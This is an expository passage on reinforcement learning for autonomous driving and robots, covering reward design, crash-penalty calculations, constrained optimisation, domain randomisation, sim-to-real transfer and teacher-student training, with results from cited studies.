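*Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving* (Knox, Allievi and colleagues, 2021) reviewed 19 publications on reinforcement learning for driving and examined ten closely. Only one of the ten fully described its reward, discount factor, time step and rules for ending an episode. Knox and colleagues wrote to the other nine teams and could then calculate total rewards for nine of the ten papers.

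The first comparison was between a trip in which the car drives well until it crashes halfway to its destination and one in which it never leaves its parking space. Nearly everyone would prefer the second, but seven of the nine reward functions gave the trip with the crash a higher total reward. This can happen if the reward for driving half the route is larger than the penalty for a collision, or if the function penalises standing still.

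The second test asks how much crash risk a reward accepts. Suppose the car completes its trip with probability p and otherwise crashes halfway. Driving and staying parked are equally good when

G(parked) = p · G(success) + (1 − p) · G(crash),

where G is the total reward without discounting. Tang's merging policy, for example, earned 100 for arriving and lost 500 for a collision. If we ignore the smaller terms and give a parked car zero, p is 5/6. Driving therefore scores higher than parking as long as the car crashes on fewer than one trip in six.

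Knox and colleagues converted their results into kilometres per crash and compared them with figures for American drivers. None of the nine rewards required safer driving than their rough estimate for a drunk 16- or 17-year-old. Even under the strictest reward, a policy could crash 2,000 times as often as that driver and still score as well as a parked car. Eight of the rewards were meant for ordinary driving, and the ninth came from a racing video game, where this standard doesn't apply.

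### The price of a crash in the Tartu study

The reward that Sisask and colleagues used in Tartu shows where such numbers come from. Reaching a waypoint earns 0.25, and a collision at v metres per second costs

C(1 + 0.1v),

where C varies between 0 and 1 during training. The researchers set it to 1 for testing. A crash at 10 metres per second then costs 2 points, as much as eight waypoints. At the speed limit, waypoints are about five seconds apart, so the penalty is equal to 40 seconds of progress.

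When C is at least 0.5, a collision ends the car's run, so the car also loses its future rewards. Each car has at most eight waypoints, so a crash at the very start forfeits up to 2 more points and brings the total loss to 4. Discounting reduces the loss of future rewards. At ten steps a second, the eight lost waypoints would be worth 0.38 points with γ = 0.99, for a total loss of 2.38, and 1.61 points with γ = 0.999, for a total of 3.61. A car with C = 0.4 loses 0.8 points for the same crash, or about three waypoints, but it loses no future rewards because its run continues.

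We can apply the indifference test to this reward too. With C = 1, a full trip earns 2 points, a crash halfway leaves the car with 1 − 2 = −1, and a parked car gets roughly zero. The reward passes the first test, but p, the break-even chance of finishing a trip safely, is only 1/3. Driving therefore scores higher than parking even if almost two trips in three end in a crash, which at 10 metres per second is about one crash every 400 metres. For the break-even rate to match San Francisco's one crash per 24,800 km, the crash penalty would have to be about 124,000 points, compared with the 0.25 points earned for a waypoint.

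The policies in the Tartu study crash much less often than their reward allows. The better one collided in 2.2% of the short Waymax scenes, or very roughly once every few kilometres. In most situations, the safest way to drive also collects the most waypoints, so a small penalty for crashes makes no difference. The size of the penalty matters when safety and progress conflict, such as when a car could take a tight gap or set off in thick fog. The indifference test measures how much risk the objective permits in such cases, and a policy can fail it but still have a fairly good record in traffic where they are rare.

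A large crash penalty can keep a planner from learning to drive. Early in training, the planner crashes on nearly every attempt, so with a penalty of 124,000 points it would quickly learn never to move. Knox and colleagues suggest starting from a policy that already drives reasonably well, or starting with a small penalty and raising it to its true value as the driving improves.

Another suggestion is to state every part of the reward in money, which would make the price assigned to each outcome easier to check. In 2020, the US Department of Transportation valued preventing one death at $11.6 million. If an hour of a passenger's time is worth $20, that equals 580,000 hours of delay. Most collisions are not fatal, but few people would accept even a nonfatal one to arrive 40 seconds earlier.

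### Constrained decision processes and the Lagrange multiplier

It is hard to say how many waypoints a crash is worth. It is easier to say how many crashes are acceptable, and a constrained Markov decision process lets engineers state the problem this way. It adds two things to an ordinary decision process: a cost function c, which records harm separately from reward, and a limit d. The task is to

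maximise E[r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …] subject to E[c₀ + γc₁ + γ²c₂ + …] ≤ d,

where E is the average over all the ways an episode might go.

The most common way to solve this uses a Lagrange multiplier, λ, which is the price of one unit of cost. If R is a policy's expected return and C its expected cost, the policy tries to maximise

R − λ(C − d).

As Wachi, Shen and Sui (2024), in *A Survey of Constraint Formulations in Safe Reinforcement Learning*, point out, the expected cost has the same mathematical form as the expected return. An ordinary algorithm such as PPO can therefore train on the combined reward r − λc. After each round of training, the program adjusts the price:

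new λ = max(0, λ + η(measured cost − d)),

where η sets how fast the price moves. The price rises while the policy exceeds the limit and falls while it stays below.

Suppose a car can merge in two ways, and the constraint allows it at most 3 seconds too close to other cars. Merging assertively earns a reward of 10 but spends 5 seconds too close, while merging cautiously earns 8 and spends 1 second too close. When the penalty weight λ is 0, the policy merges assertively and exceeds the limit by 2 seconds. With a step size of η = 0.05, λ then rises by 0.1 per round. The two manoeuvres score the same at λ = 0.5, and at 0.6 the cautious one scores higher, so the policy switches. The car is now 2 seconds under the limit, so λ falls and the policy soon switches back.

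The policy's cost averages about 3 over many rounds, but in any one round it is either 5 or 1. If training stops when the cost is 5, the final policy breaks the limit. A real network changes more gradually, but the penalty weight still tends to overshoot because it adjusts only after violations have happened. Stooke, Achiam and Abbeel (2020), in *Responsive Safety in Reinforcement Learning by PID Lagrangian Methods*, compare the usual update to a controller that reacts only to accumulated error. They add a term for the present excess and one for how fast the cost is rising, which damps the swings. *Enhance the Safety in Reinforcement Learning by ADRC Lagrangian Methods* (2026) adds a way to estimate and cancel outside disturbances, though its experiments were also only in simulation.

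Rare harms are difficult for all these methods because the program sets the penalty weight from measured harm. Suppose the limit is one crash per 10,000 drives, the policy crashes twice that often, and each round contains 1,000 drives. About 82% of rounds will contain no crash, so the weight will fall slightly after most rounds and jump after the others. It will move in the right direction on average, but with a lot of noise. A constraint also covers only the harms that c measures. If c had counted crossings of red stop lines in Tartu, a car could have met a limit of zero by driving around the lines.

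### Four kinds of limit

The best policy in the merging example merges assertively half the time and cautiously half the time, for an average cost of exactly 3. A limit on average cost allows this, and averaging can also hide much worse behavior. Suppose a severe crash has a cost of 1,000, a moment spent too close to another car has a cost of 1, and the limit is an average of 25 per episode. Policy A drives perfectly in 99 of 100 episodes and has a severe crash in the other. Policy B never crashes but gets too close ten times in every episode. Both policies have an average cost of 10, which is within the limit.

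| Limit | Policy A: one severe crash in 100 episodes | Policy B: ten close passes in every episode |
|---|---|---|
| Average cost at most 25 | Met (10) | Met (10) |
| Chance of any unsafe moment at most 5% per episode | Met (1%) | Broken (100%) |
| Average cost of the worst 10% of episodes at most 25 | Broken (100) | Met (10) |
| Cost at most 1 at every step | Broken | Met |

The limit in the second row is usually called a chance constraint. *Towards Probabilistically Safe Reinforcement Learning* states it as requiring the agent to remain in a safe set for the whole episode with probability at least 1 − δ. The constraint ignores severity, which is why Policy A meets it. It therefore works best when the unsafe set contains only serious failures. Its meaning also depends on episode length. A δ of 1% per one-hour drive would allow about 50 failures over a car's 5,000 hours of operation.

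Wachi and colleagues note that chance constraints are hard to optimise directly. One common substitute uses the fact that

P(any unsafe step) ≤ E[number of unsafe steps].

If the average number of unsafe steps per drive is at most 0.01, the chance of a failure during a drive is at most 1%. This bound can be very conservative. If each failure lasts 20 steps, the true chance is at most 0.05%, and the policy may have sacrificed a lot of progress to make it that low.

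The limit in the third row uses the conditional value at risk, which is the average cost over a set share of the worst outcomes. It accounts for severity, and good episodes can't cancel out bad ones, but someone has to choose the share. If one crash in 100,000 episodes has a cost of 1,000 and the other episodes have none, the worst 10% average only 0.1.

A stepwise limit applies at every moment, so safer behavior at other times or in other episodes can't make up for a violation. The limit can also change over time, for example with the speed limit on the road. But a car can reach a state where it can no longer obey the limit. A car that is too close to a wall to avoid hitting it hasn't yet broken a rule against collisions. The rule therefore has to forbid entering such states, and identifying them requires some knowledge of the car's dynamics. Engineers often enforce these rules with a shield,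 a component outside the policy that blocks or replaces unsafe actions.

### How often constrained methods meet their limits

Most experiments use the average limit. *CRAX* (Tomilin, Boustani and colleagues, 2026), one of the larger comparisons, tested seven constrained methods and ordinary PPO on eight simulated robot tasks, each at three levels of difficulty. In one task, a six-legged robot has to walk without putting certain feet down. Each method trained for 500 million steps, usually ten times per task. A policy counted as safe if its average cost over 128 test episodes was below 25.

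| Method | How it treats cost | Tasks within the limit | Times it had the best safe reward (of 24) |
|---|---|---|---|
| PPO | Ignores it | 12% | 2 |
| PPOCost | Subtracts it at a fixed price | 50% | 1 |
| PPO-Lagrangian | Adjusts the price as above | 96% | 2 |
| PPO-PID | Adjusts the price with damping | 79% | 1 |
| PPO-Sauté | Shows the policy its remaining budget | 25% | 1 |
| P3O | Raises a penalty after violations | 71% | 8 |
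| FOCOPS | Restricts each policy update | 83% | 6 |
| CRPO | Switches between raising reward and cutting cost | 58% | 3 |

PPO-Lagrangian was clearly the safest method, but it often earned little reward. Overall, the seven constrained methods met the limit in about two thirds of cases. Two of the easiest tasks are weak tests of safety, since even ordinary PPO stayed within the limit on them. Learning from camera images made the limit harder to meet.

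Tomilin and colleagues also measured how far four of the methods exceeded the safety limit during training on the easiest level. P3O most often had the best safe reward at the end, but it exceeded the limit by the most on seven of the eight tasks. On a task in which a humanoid robot has to stay below a speed limit, its excess, averaged over all of training, was larger than the budget itself. Two other methods also exceeded that limit during training, although all four met it at the end. PPO-PID had smaller violations than PPO-Lagrangian on every task where either had any, as Stooke and colleagues intended. Violations during training matter little in a simulator, but they would matter a great deal for a physical robot that falls over as it learns.

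In smaller studies, constrained methods often exceeded their cost limits. *Vision–Language Signals in Constrained RL* (2026) tested four constrained methods on a simulated driving task, and seven of the twelve runs had an average cost within the budget. Cost on this task rose with distance travelled, so some low-cost policies may just have driven less. *Constrained Variational Policy Optimization for Hybrid Action Spaces* (2026) reports that costs repeatedly crossed their limits during training. On a parking task with limits of 1.5 and 2, the cost of one method, CHPO, was still around 150 late in training.

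Policies that meet a limit on average cost can still have very bad episodes. *Safe on Average, Unsafe in the Tail* (2026) found policies whose average cost was within the limit but whose worst 10% of episodes averaged more than the limit. Attempts to reduce the cost of these episodes sometimes made the reward collapse before the cost came within the limit. They succeeded where a policy could reliably produce episodes that were both safe and high in reward. On other tasks, there may be no way to make the worst episodes safe without giving up most of the performance.

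A method that exceeds its safety budget less often can still exceed it by more. *Algorithm Distillation for Safe In-Context Reinforcement Learning* (2026) compared two methods on a simulated four-legged robot. The first exceeded its budget in 18% of episodes and the second in 36%, but the average excess over all episodes was the same because the first method's violations were about twice as large. The first method might be preferable for a delivery robot that brushes against hedges, while the second might be preferable if a large violation means hitting a person.

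A method can have a low 99% quantile of cost and still incur high costs in its worst episodes. *Saute RL* (2022) reports an average cost of 0.22 and a 99% quantile of zero for its own method on a simulated car task. At most 1% of episodes can therefore have had any cost, and those must have averaged at least 22. A standard Lagrangian method did much worse, with an average of 17 and a 99% quantile of 64. However, a version of the Saute RL idea came last among the seven constrained methods in *CRAX*, so one good benchmark result is weak evidence that a method will meet its cost limit elsewhere.

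These benchmarks also mostly measure frequent, mild costs, such as steps spent above a speed limit. They show that engineers can often hold such costs near a target. They provide much less evidence that engineers can hold serious crashes below one in a million drives, because 128 test episodes are far too few to measure a rate that low.

### Simple rewards, human data and explicit rules

Whether engineers penalise unsafe behaviour or set a constraint on it, they still have to decide what to reward. Many have used reward shaping, which adds rewards for behaviour that usually goes with good driving. Knox and colleagues found it in 13 of the 19 publications they reviewed, including Tang's. Examples include rewards for staying in the centre of the lane and penalties for changing lanes, although a penalty for changing lanes also discourages a car from moving away from a pedestrian who is behaving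 unpredictably. All eight research groups that described how they designed their rewards had adjusted them by trial and error until the policy drove well enough, which may fit the reward to the situations they happened to test.

Jaeger, Dauner and colleagues (2025), in *CaRL*, argue for rewarding almost nothing except progress along the route. At each step, their policy receives

(percentage of the route just completed) × (penalty factors) − T.

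The factors are 1 in normal driving and smaller when, for example, the car is speeding. A collision or a red-light violation ends the episode, with a final penalty T of 1. Completing the whole route earns 100, so a car can't collect endless reward by repeating a harmless action. Roach, a popular shaped reward, allowed this because it rewarded cars for standing still at red lights, and some policies learned to wait through the green light for the next red.

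Training with the simple reward also benefited more from large amounts of experience. With 256 samples per update, the policy trained with the Roach reward scored 34 out of 100 for driving in CARLA, and the policy trained with the simple reward scored 21. With 1,024 samples per update, the Roach policy got stuck and scored 2, while the simple-reward policy scored 38. Large batches let many simulators run in parallel, and the simple-reward policy reached 64 after 300 million samples. A rule-based planner scored 73, but it received information about the staged hazards that no real sensor could supply.

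These results show that a policy can learn to drive well from a simple reward, but not that the reward penalizes a crash by the right amount. Under CaRL's formula, a crash halfway earns 50 − 1 = 49 and a parked car earns nothing, so the reward fails the first test of Knox and colleagues. Jaeger and colleagues kept T small so that policies early in training would not learn to stay parked. Most of the points lost in a crash come from the unfinished part of the route, so a crash with 1% of the route left loses only 2 points. The driving score also multiplies progress by a penalty for each infraction, much as the reward does, so the comparison favours a policy trained on a similar measure.

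The argument for using human data is that a short reward leaves too much behaviour unspecified. Cornelisse and colleagues point out that a car rewarded only for reaching its goal safely might learn to drive there in reverse or on the wrong side of the road. The policies they anchored to human driving caused fewer at-fault collisions than those without the anchor. They also kept closer to the recorded driver's pace, running ahead or falling behind by an average of 5.6 metres, compared with 13.3 metres without the anchor.

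A policy that drives more like a human can still be less safe. The imitation model SMART scored higher for realism than the anchored policies but caused more collisions. On 200 especially difficult scenes, the anchored policies' at-fault collision rate rose to between 2.1% and 2.8%, although some of these collisions were practically unavoidable. An anchor can teach a policy what people usually do, but it is less useful in emergencies that are unlikely to occur in half an hour of driving.

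Explicit rules can cover such cases if someone can write them down. Sisask and colleagues propose a penalty for driving through a junction while the light is red, which would remove the benefit of going around the stop line. They have not found a general way to compute whether a car yielded correctly, and they suggest learning this from human drivers. It seems sensible to use rules for what a program can check and human data for conventions that are easier to demonstrate than to define.

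Neither human data nor a simple reward determines how much risk a car should accept. In the reward that Cornelisse and colleagues used, the penalty for a collision is only as large as the reward for reaching the goal, so driving scores higher than staying parked whenever the chance of a crash is below one half. Penalties this small may be necessary for learning, but they are a poor guide to when a car should refuse to set off. Engineers who want a car to stay parked in thick fog would have to increase the collision penalty after the policy has learned to drive, or set a separate limit on risk.

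## Training in simulation for a physical machine

A policy trained in simulation learns what its actions do from the simulator, and a physical machine may respond differently, even if the policy's objective is right. Engineers call the differences that change the policy's behavior the sim-to-real gap. They accept this risk because reinforcement learning needs millions of attempts, and a real robot is too slow and fragile to supply them.

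### Four parts of the sim-to-real gap

A simulator may be wrong about how the machine moves (its dynamics). OpenAI trained policies in simulation for the Shadow Dexterous Hand, a humanoid robot hand whose tendons pull its joints. In the first simulator, the two outer joints of each finger turned by about the same amount for each command. *Solving Rubik's Cube with a Robot Hand* (Akkaya, Andrychowicz and colleagues, 2019) reports that these joints bend one after the other on the physical hand, as in a human finger. A policy that relied on the simulated movement would touch an object in the wrong place.

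Sensors are often harder to simulate than movement. In *Learning Dexterous In-Hand Manipulation*, Andrychowicz, Baker and colleagues (2018) withheld touch readings from the policy because they judged the sensors too difficult to model. Each fingertip of the robot hand contains a small balloon of fluid whose pressure rises on contact but also depends on the temperature and the weather. In driving, the problem is often small or distant objects. Alberti, a policy introduced in *Pictura*, learned from simulated camera images of only 96 by 54 pixels. It ran red lights about six times as often as a similar policy that received exact information, possibly because a traffic light covered only a few pixels.

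Delay can make a good controller unstable. Suppose a car is 10 centimetres off its path. Ten times a second, it measures its deviation and steers to remove all of it. Without delay, the first correction returns it to the path. If each correction takes effect 0.1 seconds late, the car keeps correcting for a deviation that is already gone, and swings 10 centimetres to either side forever. With a delay of 0.2 seconds, the swings grow, and after one second the car is 40 centimetres off its path.

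The simulator also has to supply the other road users. The hardest scenes in the HUGSIM simulator contain cars that try to cause a collision. Rowe and colleagues found that their self-play driver yields to these cars and often gets stuck. It trained with copies of itself, which presumably never put it under this kind of pressure for long.

### Fitting the simulator to the machine

The most direct remedy is to measure the machine, which engineers call system identification. They send the same commands to the machine and the simulator, record both, and look for the simulator settings ξ (masses, friction, motor strength and so on) that minimise

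Σ ‖x_real − x_sim(ξ)‖²,

where x is the recorded position and the sum runs over the recording. Akkaya and colleagues did this for the hand's joints. They first had to add a tendon and pulleys to each simulated finger, because the original model had nothing that could make the joints bend in the right order. The better model and the calibration together improved performance significantly.

A fit is informative only about the movements in the recording. The hand moved freely in the air during these measurements, so they provided little information about how it behaves when its rubber fingertips press on a cube. A fit also describes the machine as it was on the day of the test, and can become less accurate as the machine wears. Akkaya and colleagues rebuilt parts of the hand to make its tendons last longer, and the finger tendons then lasted about five to ten times as long.

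Engineers can also correct a simulator without finding out what is wrong with it. The simulator predicts that action a in state x leads to state f(x, a). Engineers can record the state the real machine reaches, train a function g to predict the difference, and simulate with f(x, a) + g(x, a). This can capture effects that nobody has a formula for. But g is reliable only near the recorded data, and a policy trained in the corrected simulator may take the machine outside that region. The engineers then have to record more data with the new policy and repeat the process.

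Some recent systems rebuild a robot's entire workspace in simulation. In *Agentic RSR* (Li, Feng and colleagues, 2026), AI agents do this from a video. A coding agent then writes a program to do the task in the simulated scene, so the policy is ordinary code and doesn't come from reinforcement learning. Ten of 18 manipulation tasks succeeded in simulation, and eight of those ten also succeeded on the real robot. With so few tasks, the true rate of transfer could be anywhere from about 44% to 97%. The agents guess from images which objects can move or support others, although a separate agent tests some of these guesses by letting objects settle or trying a simple grasp.

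### Domain randomisation and its cost

Since no single simulator is exactly right, engineers often train on many. Domain randomisation draws the settings ξ at random from a distribution μ, usually at the start of each episode, and looks for the policy π that does best on average:

maximise E[J(π, ξ)], with ξ drawn from μ,

where J(π, ξ) is the expected return of the policy in the simulator with settings ξ. Andrychowicz and colleagues varied the size of the object by up to 5%, friction by up to 30% and masses by up to 50%. They multiplied the damping of the joints by a factor between 0.3 and 3. They also added things that their simulator lacked, including delayed commands, slack in the motors, tracking markers that froze for a moment, and small random pushes on the object.

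Designers choose these ranges largely by judgement, and the shape of the distribution matters too. *Scaffolding Dexterous Manipulation with Vision-Language Models* (2025) uses the same damping range as Andrychowicz and colleagues, 0.3 to 3 times normal, but samples the factor uniformly, so only about a quarter of its simulated robots have less damping than normal. Andrychowicz and colleagues sampled the logarithm of the factor uniformly, which puts about half of their simulated robots below normal.

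A wider training range protects the policy against more surprises but makes it worse in each particular case. To see this in the steering example, suppose the car can choose only what share of the measured deviation to correct at each step. Its score is the sum of its squared deviations, with the initial one counting as 1, so lower is better. The table gives the best share for each of three training ranges and the resulting score at four delays.

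| Delays in training | Best share | No delay | 0.1 s | 0.2 s | 0.4 s |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 1.0 | never settles | swings grow | swings grow |
| 0 or 0.1 s | 54% | 1.3 | 2.4 | 9.4 | swings grow |
| 0, 0.1 or 0.2 s | 36% | 1.7 | 2.5 | 4.1 | swings grow |

The widest range of delays makes the car safe at a delay of 0.2 seconds, but the car's score without delay is 70% worse than it could be. The range gives no protection at 0.4 seconds, which lies outside it.

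Randomisation may not reduce harm. In *Transferable Reinforcement Learning via Probabilistic Latent Embeddings and Dynamic Policy Adaptation*, Han and Feng (2026) trained policies with a limit on average cost, then tested them in 64 environments whose conditions differed from those in training.

| Task (cost limit) | Trained on one simulator: cost | Reward | Trained with randomisation: cost | Reward |
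|---|---|---|---|---|
| Robot navigation (10) | 30 | 91 | 36 | 83 |
| Driving (20) | 31 | 284 | 22 | 405 |

Randomisation clearly helped in the driving task, but not enough to meet the limit. In the navigation task, the randomised policy was slightly worse on both measures. All policies had met their limits in training, except one adversarially trained driving policy that slightly exceeded its limit of 20. Han and Feng call the test "deployment", but it also took place in simulation.

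### Inferring hidden properties while acting

Randomisation worsens performance in large part because the policy lacks information about which simulator it is in. If the car in the steering example had a measurement of its delay, it could use a different share for each delay and score 1.0, 2.4 and 3.9 at the three shortest delays, better than any policy in the table across that range.

Han and Feng prove, for a simple case, that a policy that sees only the state can't choose the best action in every environment. Suppose the same state occurs in two environments, and action A is better than action B by δ in the first but worse by δ in the second. The policy has to choose A with the same probability p in both, so it loses (1 − p)δ on average in the first and pδ in the second. At least one of these losses is δ/2 or more. Giving the policy information about the environment can remove this loss,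 which more training alone can't do.

The robot hand's policy had a memory, as OpenAI Five did. Andrychowicz and colleagues reasoned that the policy could use this memory to infer properties from its first movements, such as how heavy the object is or how fast a finger can move. Akkaya and colleagues later combined memory with automatic domain randomisation, a method that steadily makes the training simulators more varied and difficult. They found clear signs that the policy learns about its surroundings while it acts, even though its weights no longer change.

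*RMA* (2021), short for rapid motor adaptation, uses a separate module for legged robots. Training has two phases:

1. The simulator gives the policy a short code z that summarises hidden properties of the environment, such as friction or the robot's load. The policy learns to walk with the help of this code.
2. A second network learns to estimate z from the robot's recent states and actions, by minimising ‖ẑ − z‖², where ẑ is its estimate. On the real robot, the policy uses ẑ because nobody can supply z.

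In the second phase, the simulated robot already walks using the estimates, so the module practises on its own mistakes, as in DAgger.

The policy has still been trained only with perfect codes. Kumar, Li and colleagues (2022), in *Adapting Rapid Motor Adaptation for Bipedal Robots*, point out that a wrong estimate can make the robot walk badly, which matters more for a two-legged robot because it is less stable. They therefore added a third phase, in which the policy trains further by reinforcement learning with the imperfect estimates. This should teach it to tolerate errors, but only errors of the size that the module makes in simulation.

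### The argument for transfer and an icy road

The argument for transfer is that the policy should cope with the real machine if that machine resembles some member of the training family. Han and Feng make this condition an explicit assumption, requiring the real environment to fall within the range of the randomised ones.

Even if the real machine behaves like one of the simulators in the training family, the policy may still do badly on it, because training maximises average performance across the whole family. Suppose the policy fails in one of every 100,000 simulated drives on average, and simulators like the real car make up 0.1% of the family. All the failures could occur in that 0.1%, in which case the real car would fail in one drive out of 100. A share this small is quite possible. For example, if the car lies in the most extreme tenth of the range for each of three independent properties,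 only one simulator in 1,000 resembles it.

Training a policy in varied simulations does not prepare it for a hazard that none of them contained. For example, a car might be trained with the friction coefficient of dry asphalt, about 0.8, varied by 30% in both directions. Across that range, it needs between 20 and 36 metres to stop from 20 metres per second. On ice, where the coefficient is about 0.1, it needs about 200 metres, so a policy that has learned to start braking 40 metres before an obstacle will hit it.

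An adaptation module would probably not help in time. At a steady speed on a straight road, the tyres need very little grip, so the car's recent states and actions look almost the same on ice as on asphalt. The difference becomes obvious only when the car brakes or turns sharply. Even then, the module's estimate could be badly wrong, because it has never learned to recognise ice from these data. Han and Feng's method assumes an unknown but fixed environment, and they leave the case of a dry road suddenly becoming icy for future work.

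A simulator doesn't need to contain the cause of a problem if it contains similar effects. A crosswind moves a car in much the same way as a random push, so a policy trained with random pushes may handle wind that nobody simulated. This is a good reason to expect policies to transfer to some conditions the simulator leaves out. But ice reduces the car's ability to brake and steer, and practice with small pushes doesn't cover that. A ladder lying on the road is a different problem, since the car moves normally but its cameras show something that never appeared in training.

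Engineers could add ice to the simulated training conditions, but a policy that can't tell ice from asphalt would have to treat every road as possibly icy to stay safe. A car that can see 40 metres ahead could safely drive at about 90 km/h on the dry road but only 32 km/h on ice. If ice were rare in training, the policy might instead keep driving fast and crash on ice, because those crashes would barely affect the average reward. A sensor that detects ice would help this car more than further randomisation.

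### Robot hands, legged robots and racing drones

These methods have nevertheless produced impressive machines. The robot hand is the closest link between games and robots, because Andrychowicz and colleagues trained it with OpenAI Five's unmodified PPO software. The software ran on 384 computers with 16 processor cores each and generated about two years of simulated experience per hour. OpenAI reused only the training method, so nothing the OpenAI Five network had learned about planning transferred to the hand.

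The hand's first task was to turn a block or an eight-sided prism to a given orientation. Each time it succeeded, it received a new target, until it dropped the object. It earned a reward of 5 for each target and lost 20 for a drop. The physical hand performed well after training entirely in simulation, and used several grips that people also use, without being shown any. It worked inside a cage in which 16 tracking cameras measured the positions of its fingertips. Three ordinary cameras could locate the object.

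The hand later solved a Rubik's cube, again with a policy trained only in simulation. An ordinary program worked out the sequence of moves, typically about 20 for a well-scrambled cube, and the policy only had to carry out each move. In some experiments, sensors inside the cube measured how far each face had turned, which made the task easier than with a normal cube. The demonstration is strong evidence that fine control can transfer from simulation to a physical hand, but it is hardly evidence about planning over long horizons.

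According to Kumar and colleagues, adaptation methods had enabled four-legged robots to walk on difficult terrain by 2022. Walking favours transfer from simulation in one respect, because the robot's feet strike the ground several times a second and it constantly receives information about the surface, whereas a car on ice may receive none until it has to brake.

In 2022, a drone-racing system called Swift became the first to beat champion-level human pilots in head-to-head races. *MonoRace* (2026) lists dependence on outside equipment, such as a motion-tracking system, as a remaining obstacle to practical use. In April 2025, a competition in Abu Dhabi with a $1 million prize fund tested drones outside their developers' laboratories. According to *SkyDreamer* (2025), it led to the first champion-level victory in a race that the drone's developers had not organised, and the winning drone perceived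 the course with a single cheap camera.

*SkyDreamer* describes the champion-level drone systems as modular, with separate components for tasks such as perception and control. The alternative is an end-to-end policy, a single network that turns camera images directly into commands. *SkyDreamer* notes that no earlier end-to-end system combined full transfer from simulation, onboard computing and champion-level flight. In some of the earlier experiments, a real drone flew using computer-rendered images based on motion-tracking data, so its network never received images from a real camera. Developers had also limited the drones' thrust in software.

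A race is also an unusual test of safety because the course is known, the flight is short, and a pilot who wants to win may reasonably accept a considerable risk of crashing. *On Your Own* (2025), a paper on drone racing without equipment in the arena, lists safety, races that mix people and robots, and better transfer from simulation among the open problems.

### Informed teachers and what students can't see

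Learning to drive and learning to see at the same time takes a lot of computation. Many researchers therefore train a student with realistic sensors to copy a teacher with exact information, as Rowe and colleagues did. In one of their tests, a small camera-based network that copied a teacher reached a given driving score in about 3,000 times fewer steps than one trained by reinforcement learning from images.

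The drawback is that a teacher may act on things that the student can't see. *Pictura* measured this by removing one road user at a time from 16 simulated scenes, 88,000 times in all, and recording how much each policy's probability of braking changed. Removing a completely hidden road user changed that probability for a policy with exact information, but not for Alberti, which learned only from camera views.

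Both policies then approached blind corners. Alberti slowed down whether or not a car was hidden behind the corner, while the informed policy accelerated when there was none. Accelerating is sensible for a policy that can detect hidden cars, but it is a dangerous example for a student policy that can't.

The student's training objective can make this worse. Suppose a car is hidden behind one blind corner in ten. The teacher brakes at that corner and accelerates at the other nine, but all ten look the same to the student. If training minimises the absolute difference from the teacher's path, the student does best by copying the most common response, so it learns to accelerate at every blind corner. A careful human with the same view would slow down at all of them. *Pictura* tested the informed policy but not a student trained from it, so this remains a prediction, though a very plausible one.

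Andrychowicz and colleagues avoided the problem by giving the extra information only to the value function, which is needed only during training. The policy saw only what the real system could measure. *Pictura* goes further and trains everything, including the value function, from simulated camera views, for 50 billion steps or about 35 million km of driving. On unfamiliar road layouts from Waymo's recordings, the resulting policy, Alberti, reached 86% of its goals, compared with 72% for the informed policy. It also collided less often than the informed policy on these layouts, but more often on the training maps. However, the simulator drew the Waymo layouts in the same simple style as the training maps, and Alberti has never driven from real camera images.

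### Gigapixel and the step to real images

Rowe and colleagues train in three stages and move from simulated to real images. Their simulator, Gigapixel, draws the view from each car's cameras, but shows vehicles and people as plain boxes, lane markings as flat strips and traffic lights as small spheres. This is about a thousand times faster than drawing realistic images with HUGSIM.

The first step is to train the teacher, a small network, in much the same way as Gigaflow's policy. Training ran for 25 billion steps of 0.3 seconds each, or about 240 years of simulated time, and took one day on eight graphics processors.

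In the second stage, a much larger student learns to plan from the simple images. At each training state, the program copies the simulation and lets the teacher continue driving in the copy for four seconds. The teacher's path becomes the student's target. The program discards paths that include a collision or leave the road, so the student doesn't copy the teacher's worst mistakes. At first the teacher does most of the driving, but its share falls steadily until the student controls every vehicle.

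The third stage adapts the student's perception. The student has two parts, one that turns images into an internal description of the scene and one that turns this description into a path. Rowe and colleagues collected about 100,000 real images from recorded drives and drew the same moments in Gigapixel's simple style. They then froze the planning part and trained only the perception part to minimise

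difference between planned paths + λ · ‖E_real − E_sim‖²,

where E_real and E_sim are the internal descriptions of the real and the simulated image, and λ sets the weight of the second term. If the two descriptions match, the planner can use what it learned in simulation without further training.

Both choices mattered. Without the second term of the formula, the simpler of the two student versions scored 18.5 out of 100 on HUGSIM, down from 33.2. When the researchers also let the planning part change, the score fell to 15.8, presumably because the planner lost some of what it had learned in self-play.

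The table compares the stronger version, which chooses among 64 possible paths, with the same network trained to imitate human drivers. Some of the imitation training also included SimScale, a set of simulated examples of recovering from mistakes. The HUGSIM score is the share of the route completed multiplied by a score for safety and comfort.

| Training | HUGSIM: easy | Medium | Hard | Extreme | Overall | NAVSIM-v2 |
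|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human driving | 73.3 | 34.6 | 18.8 | 32.5 | 35.7 | 48.3 |
| Human driving and SimScale | 64.8 | 50.3 | 16.8 | 25.8 | 38.1 | 54.7 |
| Gigapixel | 67.4 | 51.9 | 19.1 | 21.6 | 38.5 | 50.1 |

All of these scores come from simulation rather than road driving. HUGSIM reconstructs recorded scenes, and the policy then drives through them. NAVSIM-v2 starts from recorded moments and artificially shifted versions of them, and simulates only the path the policy plans from each one.

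Gigapixel's overall lead in HUGSIM is very small, and even this stronger version completed only half of its route on average. The result is still notable because its planner learned to drive without copying any human paths. Self-play also seems to have taught it to recover from unusual positions, as expected. In NAVSIM-v2, it did better than the plain imitation policy from the shifted positions (63.5 against 59.4), which test this kind of recovery, but worse from the recorded ones (77.8 against 80.9).

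The weakness of Gigapixel's policy is the extreme scenes, in which other cars try to cause collisions. Rowe and colleagues argue that the imitation policy does better there because it drives fast enough to escape, which isn't a safe way to drive in general. Over all scenes, the imitation policy's average collision speed was 5.3 metres per second, compared with 1.9 for Gigapixel's policy. A collision at the higher speed involves more than seven times as much energy. This supports their view that the imitation policy drives less safely, but Gigapixel's policy gets stuck whenever other cars behave aggressively, which is also a problem.

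Rowe and colleagues acknowledge that a world of boxes and lines leaves out debris, unusual obstacles, weather and lighting. Adapting the perception system can train it to recognise wet asphalt as road, provided the real images include wet asphalt. The planner still won't learn to brake more gently there, because it stays frozen and the target is always the path it would have chosen in the simple world. The real images also come from ordinary recorded driving, so they include few views from a car already halfway off the road. The planner was trained many times to recover from such positions, but on a real car the recovery would depend on a perception system trained on few images of them.

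## Proofs and tests of safety after transfer

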